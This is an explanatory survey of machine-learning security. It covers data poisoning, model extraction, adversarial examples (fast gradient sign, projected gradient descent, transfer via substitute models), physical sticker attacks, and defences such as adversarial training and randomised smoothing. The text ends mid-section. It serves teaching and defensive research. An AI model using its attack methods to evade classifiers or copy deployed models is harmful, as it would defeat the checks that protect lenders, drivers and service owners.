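# Present-day machine learning security problems: adversarial examples, model stealing, and unexplained or biased algorithmic behaviour

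## What can go wrong in a deployed machine-learning system?

In machine learning, a training procedure derives a program's rules from thousands or millions of past cases, so a programmer doesn't have to write out how to spot a spam email or a risky borrower. Banks, hospitals and carmakers now use such systems for live decisions. Some failures require an attacker, who alters an input, corrupts the training examples or copies the finished model. Others happen without an attacker. A system may refuse someone a loan for reasons nobody can explain, treat one group of people worse than another, or damage something its designers did not think to account for.

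Research on the attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and it has grown quickly. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) counted more than 200 papers in the previous two years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 between 2021 and July 2024. Although the two counts probably used different methods, they clearly show growth.

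### A loan model, from past records to live decisions

Take a bank that wants a program to decide on loan applications. It has records of past borrowers: their income, their existing debt, and whether they repaid. These records are the training data, and the known outcome of each one is its label. A *model* is a function with adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, which training fits to the data. A very small one has three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b:

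score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The second line converts any score into a number between 0 and 1, which the bank interprets as the probability of repayment. The bank approves the loan if the number is 0.5 or above. This model is a *classifier* because it assigns every applicant one of a fixed set of labels, here "approve" or "refuse".

The parameters start as guesses, say w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −1 and b = −1, with money in units of $10,000. A past borrower with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $10,000 then scores 0, which makes p = 0.5. She repaid. The *loss* measures how wrong the model was. For this kind of model, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, which here is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. For this borrower, the slopes are −2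 for w₁ and −0.5 for both w₂ and b. Raising any of the three lowers the loss, and raising w₁ lowers it fastest.

Training takes a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the parameters become 0.7, −0.95 and −0.95. The probability for this borrower rises to 0.71 and her loss falls to 0.34. Training repeats this over all the records many times, until the average loss stops falling. The same principle applies to large models, which have billions of parameters instead of three.

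The bank tests the model on records it kept out of training and measures the share the model gets right. If that share is high enough, the bank deploys the model, usually behind an *API* (application programming interface), which is a network address that other software can contact. The software sends a loan application to this address and receives a decision, often with the probability attached. Each such exchange is called a query. The API may serve brokers and car dealers as well as the bank's own website.

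Suppose the bank adds an assistant that reads applicants' letters and answers their questions. The assistant runs on a *language model*, which predicts the next piece of text. Companies use language models to answer questions, write text and take actions. Training a language model also uses a loss and its gradient, with the next piece of text as the label.

Each of these parts lets in a different problem.

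| Part of the loan system | What can go wrong | Attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Someone plants false records to change what the model learns (data poisoning) | Yes |
| Past records | Unfair refusals from earlier years shape the new model (discrimination) | No |
| Loss | Only wrong forecasts of repayment count, so harm to anything else costs nothing (side effects) | No |
| Parameters | There are too many for anyone to read off the reason for a refusal (opacity) | No |
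| Application form | An applicant adjusts a few entries until the decision flips (adversarial example) | Yes |
| API | A competitor sends queries and fits a copy to the answers (model extraction) | Yes |
| Decisions | The bank sees repayment only from people it approved, so wrong refusals never show up in later data (feedback loop) | No |
| Assistant | Instructions hidden in an uploaded letter take over (prompt injection), or a user gets round the developer's rules (jailbreak) | Yes |

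An attacker can use the gradient too, because the calculation that gives a slope for each parameter also gives one for each input. In the toy model after its first training step, declaring $10,000 less debt raises the score by 0.95, while declaring $10,000 more income raises it by only 0.7. A dishonest applicant who knows this can gain more by understating debt than by overstating income by the same amount.

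The attacker usually does not have to break in, either. Kumar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and Harvard, list eleven kinds of attack and judge that seven of them violate no traditional rule about access. The attacker sends queries as any customer is entitled to, so passwords and firewalls do little to help. In one of their cases, which is close to the bank's situation, researchers recovered a credit-risk model from BigML, a commercial machine-learning service, with 1,150 queries in ten minutes.

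### How NIST classifies attacks

A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling a system secure means little without one. A loan model might hold up well against applicants who can change one entry on the form but fail against a broker who can submit a thousand forms a day and compare the results.

Vassilev and colleagues provide a common vocabulary for such statements. They classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

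Predictive AI assigns a label or a number, as the loan classifier does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. In early 2025, most industrial uses of AI were still predictive.

Poisoning happens during training. Evasion, NIST's term for attacks with adversarial examples, happens after deployment, as do the privacy attacks its report covers. With generative systems, one company often trains a general model on text from across the internet, and others adapt it and build products on it, so a weakness introduced early can reach many products.

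**Goals.** For predictive systems there are three.

- *Availability breakdown:* other users can no longer rely on the service, for instance because poisoned records have made the loan model useless for everybody.
- *Integrity violation:* the system produces the output that the attacker wants, such as approval of one bad loan.
- *Privacy compromise:* restricted information leaks out, such as whether a certain person's record was in the training data.

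*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) used this division before the NIST report did. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, in which the attacker gets past the owner's restrictions on the system's output. A jailbreak of the bank's assistant is an example.

**Capabilities.** An attacker of a predictive system may control the training data, test inputs, model parameters or source code, or may only be able to send queries. NIST's list of capabilities also includes a restriction called "label limit", under which the attacker can insert examples but cannot choose their labels. A borrower is in that position because the bank records whether the loan was repaid. For generative systems, the list includes *resource control*, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read. Prompt injection through an uploaded letter depends on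 this power.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with *white-box* access can see the model's parameters, and NIST's definition also includes the training data and the design. An attacker with *black-box* access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between, as when someone knows the design but not the parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers study it because it tests a system against the worst case, and a defence that relies on secrecy may fail after one leak.

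An attacker's knowledge of a model may not match their ability to attack it. A former employee, for example, may remember every parameter of the loan model but be able to submit only one application.

Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy compromise, though a lay reader would probably call it theft of a trade secret. They explain that traditional cybersecurity would use the term "confidentiality", whereas this field uses "privacy" for secrets about both the model and the people in its training data. The shared term can mislead anyone choosing a defence. For example, differential privacy protects the training data by limiting how much a model's output can reveal about any single record, but it gives no guarantee against copying the model.

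The report's index also omits model extraction from its list of attacks on generative systems, although the text and the diagram of generative attacks both include it. The index lists it only under attacks on predictive systems, so a reader who consulted nothing else could wrongly conclude that nobody can extract a language model. NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice of an error in the index since June 2025, but the notice concerns the index's first page, and the generative privacy attacks are on the second.

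### Failures that need no attacker

The NIST report leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Kumar and colleagues cover both kinds of failure in one document. They list six unintentional failures, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". These include side effects and distributional shift, where conditions after deployment differ from those in training, as when a bank trains its model in a boom and uses it in a recession. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that such failures can enter at many points between design and use, in addition to the coding errors that any software may contain. Opacity and discrimination are not among the six, but they belong with them because the usual test misses them in much the same way as it misses an attack.

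That test measures average accuracy on held-out records. Suppose the loan model is right about 9,500 of 10,000 test applicants, or 95%. If 500 of the applicants are recent immigrants with short credit histories, and the model is wrong about 200 of them, their error rate is 40%, against about 3% for everybody else. Overall accuracy is still 95%. Or suppose someone has poisoned the training data so that the model approves any request for exactly $7,413. If no test applicant asked for that sum, measured accuracy is again 95%. The test also wouldn't reveal that a model reaches correct decisions for bad reasons, or that its approvals push borrowers into debts elsewhere that the bank never records.

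Poisoning that aims to ruin a model for all users usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, as Vassilev and colleagues note, because it lowers average performance. Narrowly targeted poisoning is more dangerous because it may barely change the average. Vassilev and colleagues also observe that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less resistant to attack and less fair. A developer who watches only the average is likely to miss both problems, which is a good reason to study them together.

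### The case against calling it all "security"

Grouping attacks with accidents can blur the distinction between security and safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue that using these terms loosely dilutes research and leads policymakers to the wrong remedies. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack. Bias is a safety problem under these definitions. A medical system can be well protected against data theft and still be unsafe because its errors fall on one group of patients.

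Their example of sending a message shows why accidental and deliberate failures need different tools. Noise on the line may garble the message, and a checksum, a short number computed from the text, will reveal the damage. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because they can compute a new one. Detecting that kind of change takes a code that depends on a secret key.

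Whether the bank is to blame also depends on the kind of failure. The bank is a victim when a fraudster poisons its loan records, but it is at fault when it turns down qualified applicants from one district because it never checked its model's error rates there, and the applicants are the victims. Calling both "security problems" would let the bank describe its own negligence as something that happened to it.

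This objection is right that "security" is best kept for cases with an adversary. But intent separates the cases less clearly than the message example suggests. An unintended bias may be one that nobody could have foreseen or one that a few hours of testing would have found, so calling it a safety problem does not settle who was negligent either. The tools for handling attacks and accidents also overlap more than they do in cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on, and that most defences are in use because they appear to work. Much of the assurance against both attacks and accidents therefore comes from testing.

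Accidental and adversarial failures have separate names, but there are good reasons to study them together, since the same weakness often allows both. An applicant who enters a monthly salary as annual income by mistake and one who lies about it may send the model identical numbers. Kumar and colleagues cite a similar point about road signs, that a stop sign knocked down by the wind is a more likely hazard than one altered by an attacker. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, groups accidental and adversarial failures under the same risks. For example, a model may memorise credit card numbers by accident, and an attacker may try to learn whose data it was trained on.

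Lin and colleagues want the two to be managed together. A security breach can cause an accident, as when someone hijacks a self-driving car, and an attacker can exploit a known bias. The cause of a problem is also often unclear when it is discovered. If defaults at the bank suddenly rise, the reason may be a recession, a data error or a fraudster who has worked out what the model scores highly, and investigators have to be able to check for all three.

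## Why can a tiny change to an input fool a model?

A loan form has only a few entries, so an applicant who wants to flip the decision usually has to lie noticeably about one of them. A photograph has thousands of values. CIFAR-10, a dataset researchers often use for tests, contains small pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. An attacker can shift all of them slightly at once, so that the picture looks the same to a person but the model puts it in another class.

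Let x be the picture, y its correct label and L the loss. The attacker looks for a change d that solves this problem:

maximise L(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every input value i

The attacker changes only the input, not the model's parameters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, a bound of e = 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight levels of brightness. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label changes the input to lower the loss for that label.

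Without the bound, the attacker could replace a picture of a frog with one of a ship, and the model would be right to change its answer. Some researchers limit the overall length of d, or the number of pixels that change, instead of the change to each pixel. A proof or defence that holds for one measure may fail for another.

### From spam filters to photographs

Adversarial examples became famous in 2014, but *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces attacks on learned classifiers back to 2004, when spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding harmless ones.

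*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used the gradient to find such changes systematically. The target was a program that detects malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords in the file's structure. Removing content might break a file, so the attacker could only add keywords. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear classifier could almost always get a malicious file through with five to ten additions. Neural networks (models built from many layers of simple units) looked safer at first because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient gave no useful direction. Adding a term to the attack that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones largely removed that advantage.

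Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried. In one set of pictures, a leading image classifier of the time labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Random noise had far less effect. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hard for people to read, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

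In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Early explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity, and Szegedy and colleagues had thought that adversarial examples lay in rare pockets of the input space that random sampling would almost never hit.

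### Many small changes add up

The loan model is a linear classifier, because its score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a similar model for pictures has 3,072 inputs and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change now pushes the score in the same direction, so the total is

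3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker chose the signs by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel. The typical size of the total would grow with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The aligned change shifts the score about 55 times as far as the random change, although it moves no pixel any further. Suppose the score was −0.5, which the formula from the loan model converts into a probability of 0.38. The aligned change raises the score to 0.46 and the probability to 0.61, so the label flips. The random change leaves the probability at about 0.38.

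In general, with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the aligned change is e × m × n and the random one is roughly e × m × √n. The gap widens as n grows, and it explains why a model can withstand a lot of ordinary noise and still be easy to attack.

High dimension alone doesn't guarantee that a small change can fool a model. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that the original score also grows with the number of inputs, so a fixed small e may not be enough to overturn it. For a linear model, the smallest e that reaches the boundary is the score's distance from zero divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example above, that is 0.5/30.72, or about four brightness steps. If the score had been −5, the attacker would need about 41 steps, which would be easy to see.

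But an experiment contradicts the same paper's further claim that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples at all. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of altered ones. The changes were large, up to a quarter of the full brightness range per pixel, though people could still read the digits.

### Following the gradient

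For a linear model the best direction is simply the signs of the weights. A deep network has no single list of weights on its inputs, so the attacker uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the inputs instead. The *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear near x and takes one step:

d = e × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L stands for the list of slopes, or gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. The attacker needs to calculate the gradient only once. On CIFAR-10, with e = 0.1 on specially scaled images, this step caused errors on 87% of test images, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

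The slopes are exact only at x and may change along the way, so the iterated form takes many shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel outside the permitted range, the method moves it back to the edge of that range. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this extension to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016, and most researchers now use a version called *projected gradient descent*. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) ran this version for 100 steps against an ordinary network that classified 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The network's accuracy fell to 3.7% with a bound of 3/255 and to 0.7% with a bound of 8/255.

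### Why an example made for one model often fools another

Both methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access doesn't have the parameters, but can often fool the model anyway because adversarial examples *transfer*, meaning an image built to fool one model frequently fools a different one.

Szegedy and colleagues measured this transfer between models on handwritten digits. Images built to fool a linear classifier also caused error rates of 36% and 27% in two neural networks, while random noise of the same size caused no errors. Transfer even occurred between models trained on separate halves of the data. But images built for the smaller of the two networks fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time.

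An attacker who can't see a model's parameters can train a substitute. They collect some inputs, get the target model's labels for them, train their own model on those labels and compute gradients on that model. Biggio and colleagues gave their hypothetical attacker only 100 files, a fifth of the number in the target's training set, and the attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge of the target. The substitute can be a poor copy as long as its gradients near the input point in roughly the same direction as the target's. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gives less protection than its owner might expect.

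An attacker does not always need to calculate a new change for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single fixed pattern to almost any natural photograph changes a network's answer with high probability, and that the same pattern also works on other networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by arguing that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights and so share weak directions. In their test, when a deep network and a simple linear-style classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. There would be no reason to expect such agreement if each model's errors were unique to it. But the explanation leaves open why different models develop the same weak directions.

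### Is it linearity, hidden features or geometry?

One advantage of the linear account is that it led to an effective attack that takes little compute. It also predicts that adding random noise in training should help little, because random changes mostly cancel out. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested this, a network trained with random changes of ±e at each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for one trained without them.

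Taken literally, though, the account is false. Many networks compute a function made of a huge number of flat pieces, and the function is exactly linear only within each piece. The literal account requires a picture and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated the boundaries between pieces and found that the two lie on different ones. It also found significantly more boundaries in the adversarial direction than in a random direction. A looser version of the account is compatible with this result, because the slope may change at each boundary and still point roughly the same way. The success of the one-step attack suggests that the slope often does this.

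#### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed the shared directions to the data. They define a *feature* as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. If each image x has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful when y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Features that are useful but not robust help a model classify ordinary pictures but can mislead it under attack. Training only for accuracy does not penalise a model for using them.

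In their main experiment, they took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. The new model scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

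Faint traces of the visible content might have affected that result, so a second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence. In it, all images from the same original class received the same wrong label, so that all dogs were labelled as cats, for example. A model that learned from the visible content would label every dog in the test a cat and do worse than chance. The model's accuracy was 43.7%, so the small alterations must have carried information about the classes.

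This also explains transfer, because if the fragile patterns are in the data, separately trained models will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original model's adversarial examples.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the two main tests in 2026 and got 62.0% and 33.4%, so the central finding holds up. They found less support for a second claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on a dataset of mostly robust features produces a fairly robust model. In the replication, a model trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy at a bound of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where a model trained directly against attacks kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that the fragile features had come back because nothing in the new data prevented the network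 from using them.

They also identified another kind of adversarial example, which they call bugs. To find them, they trained four more networks that differed from the target only in their random starting values. If an altered picture fooled the target but hardly changed the average answer of the other four, it was probably exploiting a quirk of the target. Small rotations, crops and colour shifts restored the correct label for bugs about 86% of the time, and new models trained on bugs were only about 10% accurate, roughly the same as guessing. By the loosest criterion, about 40% of successful attacks looked like bugs with a bound of 3/255, but only 0.2% did with a bound of 8/255. Hidden features therefore seem to explain most successful attacks at the larger bound, but many at the smaller bound need another explanation.

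Researchers still dispute how real the hidden features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found them largely useless for training methods that do not rely on labels, which suggests that they are shortcuts for one way of training. Calling the features invisible may also be too strong. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that many networks produced for the same picture. Much of the noise cancelled out and recognisable shapes emerged, including a frog.

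#### Whether geometry makes them unavoidable

Other researchers have asked if any classifier could avoid the problem. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, began with points on a sphere of radius 1. Colour one half of an ordinary globe, then add every point within a distance of 0.1 of the coloured half. The coloured part now covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere in n dimensions, the share is at least

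1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1) × 0.1² / 2)

For n = 3,072 this leaves out less than one seven-millionth of the surface. Almost every point is a short step from the other half, whatever the shape of the boundary, because a half-sphere grows least of all regions its size when every point within a short step is added to it. If a classifier assigns a class no more than half of the sphere, and the examples of that class are well spread out, nearly all of them are either already misclassified or a short step from being misclassified.

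*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) tested models on telling two concentric spheres apart. It concluded that in high dimensions, even when a model has a very low error rate, most of the points it classifies correctly can be close to one it misclassifies.

Real images, however, fit better into a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, than onto a sphere over which they are spread evenly. In the cube, the guarantee depends on how the change is measured. It is nearly useless when the limit applies to each pixel. At e = 8/255, the basic formula gives a negative lower bound on the probability, which tells us nothing because no probability is negative. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and show that it does not come from a careless proof.

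They then increased the number of pixels without adding information, by replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the fundamental limit unchanged if the permitted change grows in proportion to the image. In experiments, enlarged digits with 3,136 input values were also far harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The complexity of the images seems to matter more than their size.

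Geometric arguments thus set limits, but they don't show that today's models are near those limits on photographs. They can still apply where learned features can't be the explanation. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends this kind of proof to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data.

#### Too many features in too little space

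A more recent explanation is that features inside the network interfere with each other. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. The features then have to share directions, so activating one slightly activates others. Normal inputs activate few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many together, and the interference adds up inside the network, like the sum in the linear case. If 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.01, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the target feature appears to rise by 1.

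Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In a real image network, they could test only whether such training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted which input changes would best fool small artificial networks. The attacks found by projected gradient descent had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to these predictions, on a scale where random changes score about 0. The share of attacks that also worked on another such network rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike.

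Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them. That seems right, since a plain linear classifier of 3s and 7s is also easy to fool. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account to the previous one by arguing that training against attacks makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to pack in and they interfere less. The accounts are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest, but none has yet been shown to cover every case.

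### Stickers, spectacles and real roads

An attacker who can send a file directly to a model controls every pixel, but on a street the camera, distance and light alter the image before it reaches the model. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) cites work by Kurakin and colleagues in which adversarial changes still misled a classifier when the images came through a camera.

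Two demonstrations made physical attacks famous. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned spectacle frames that let wearers avoid recognition or pass as somebody else. The researchers knew the parameters of the networks they attacked and took the photographs under controlled indoor light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. In 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car, their classifier misread it as the sign they had chosen. But they had trained the classifier themselves and gave it images already cropped to the sign, and anyone walking past could see the stickers.

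An attack that fools a classifier may not fool a car that uses it. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot note that an altered stop sign is dangerous if the car lacks safeguards such as a map of known stop signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall success was much lower than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to prevent detection throughout the car's approach.

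### Do real attackers bother?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accept that models are fragile but doubt that tiny changes have much to do with security. They argue that most papers on defences assume an attacker is given a random image and may alter it only imperceptibly, and they question whether real attackers face these restrictions.

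One example is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade automatic copyright detection. The stream must show the match but need not look identical to the original. Viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a crop, a border or a recording of a television screen. People already use such tricks. Someone trying to fool face recognition may likewise wear any disguise that does not arouse suspicion, because a guard has no "original image" to compare it with. Malware makers can use any program that does its job.

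The loan applicant also has no reason to keep the lie to within a few dollars, because nobody at the bank knows what the honest answers would have been. A model that withstood every tiny change could still approve the loan after a large one.

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) combined industry case studies with a review of recent academic papers. They concluded that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given low priority to defences against the attacks studied in academia. This evidence is incomplete, since a company is less likely to notice an attack that leaves no visible trace. Even so, an attacker who can succeed by cropping a video has little reason to compute gradients.

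Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their critique, since the limits on the attacker in that work came from the task. In the PDF experiment, for example, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them because of how the file format works, and the result did not have to look unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues also accept that there are reasons other than security to study small changes.

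Gradient attacks are most likely to be worth the effort when simple tricks no longer work and the attacker can submit digital files directly, as with malware scanners and filters on uploaded images. In these cases, the attacker can also test a file on a substitute model before submitting it, and may need to succeed only once.

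## How well do defences against adversarial examples work?

Attackers may compute gradients to fool a malware scanner or an upload filter, so its owner needs a model whose answers stay the same when the input changes slightly. The most successful defence so far is to attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. On CIFAR-10, the best model on the standard leaderboard correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures (its *clean accuracy*) and 75.28% of pictures under attack at a bound of 8/255 (its *robust accuracy*). The ordinary network that Crawford and colleagues attacked scored 94.1% and 0.7%.

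### Training against the attacker

Ordinary training looks for parameters w that make the average loss small. *Adversarial training* looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a maximum inside a minimum:

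minimise over w: average of [ maximum of L(w, x + d, y) over all d with |dᵢ| ≤ e ]

For a linear model the inner maximum is easy to calculate. Suppose the toy classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 gives a score of 0.5 to a picture labelled +1. This is correct, with a loss of 0.47. At a bound of 8/255, an attacker can lower the score by 0.96, to −0.46, which makes the model wrong and raises the loss to 0.95. Adversarial training tries to reduce this higher loss. It can do so by raising the picture's original score or by shrinking the weights, which limits how far the attacker can lower the score.

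A deep network has no such formula, so training alternates between attack and repair:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within the bound.
2. Run several steps of projected gradient descent on the pictures, to raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two brightness levels each, with a bound of eight levels.
3. Calculate the gradient with respect to the parameters on the altered pictures, with their true labels, and step against it to lower the loss.
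4. Repeat with new attacks, because the old ones were made for the old parameters.

Step 3 treats the altered picture as fixed, although the worst alteration depends on the network's parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. It shows that the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the parameters equals the slope of the loss when the worst altered picture is held fixed. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

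A more serious worry is that the attack in step 2 may miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Training against a weak attack does leave gaps. When the allowed changes were large, networks trained only on the one-step fast gradient sign method learned to handle the changes it produced but had no resistance to the iterated version.

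Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean pictures and 45.8% under their strongest attack. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean pictures. Network size also mattered, because a boundary that stays some distance from every picture is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. When trained against strong attacks, some small networks assigned every picture to one class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that using the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

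### A guarantee from random noise

A model that withstands one attack may still be fooled by a better one. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, testing a model with an attack therefore gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A proof of robustness gives a lower bound, but calculating the exact figure is intractable for large networks.

*Randomised smoothing* provides such a proof without examining the network's insides. The procedure makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, asks the network to classify them all, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture without changing that answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class wins a share p of the copies, the safe radius is at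 least

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No change whose total length is below 0.64 can alter the answer, whatever attack produced it. (Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.)

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and altering the picture shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case, the boundary of the top class is flat and at right angles to the shift. Since 90% of the cloud is on the near side, the boundary is then 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. A shift of that size brings the centre to the boundary, where the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a larger radius can't be guaranteed from p alone if the remaining votes may all go to one rival class.

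A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, shifts each value by about three brightness levels. The usual bound of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels in every value, for a total length of up to 1.74. To certify that length with the same noise, the top class would have to win about 99.97% of the noisy copies.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of a picture to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a value that p very probably exceeds. The chance of certifying a false radius was at most 0.1%. If the value is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Certifying one picture took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5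 and 12% at a radius of 3. More noise extends the radius but hides more of the picture, and clean accuracy fell from 67% at the noise level used for the smaller radius to 44% at the level used for the larger one.

The certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. Proofs also depend on the software that checks them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, cites work by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

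### Why published defences kept failing

Most defences come with no proof of robustness, so their inventors attack them and report how many images the model still classifies correctly. For years these reports greatly overstated robustness, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to it.

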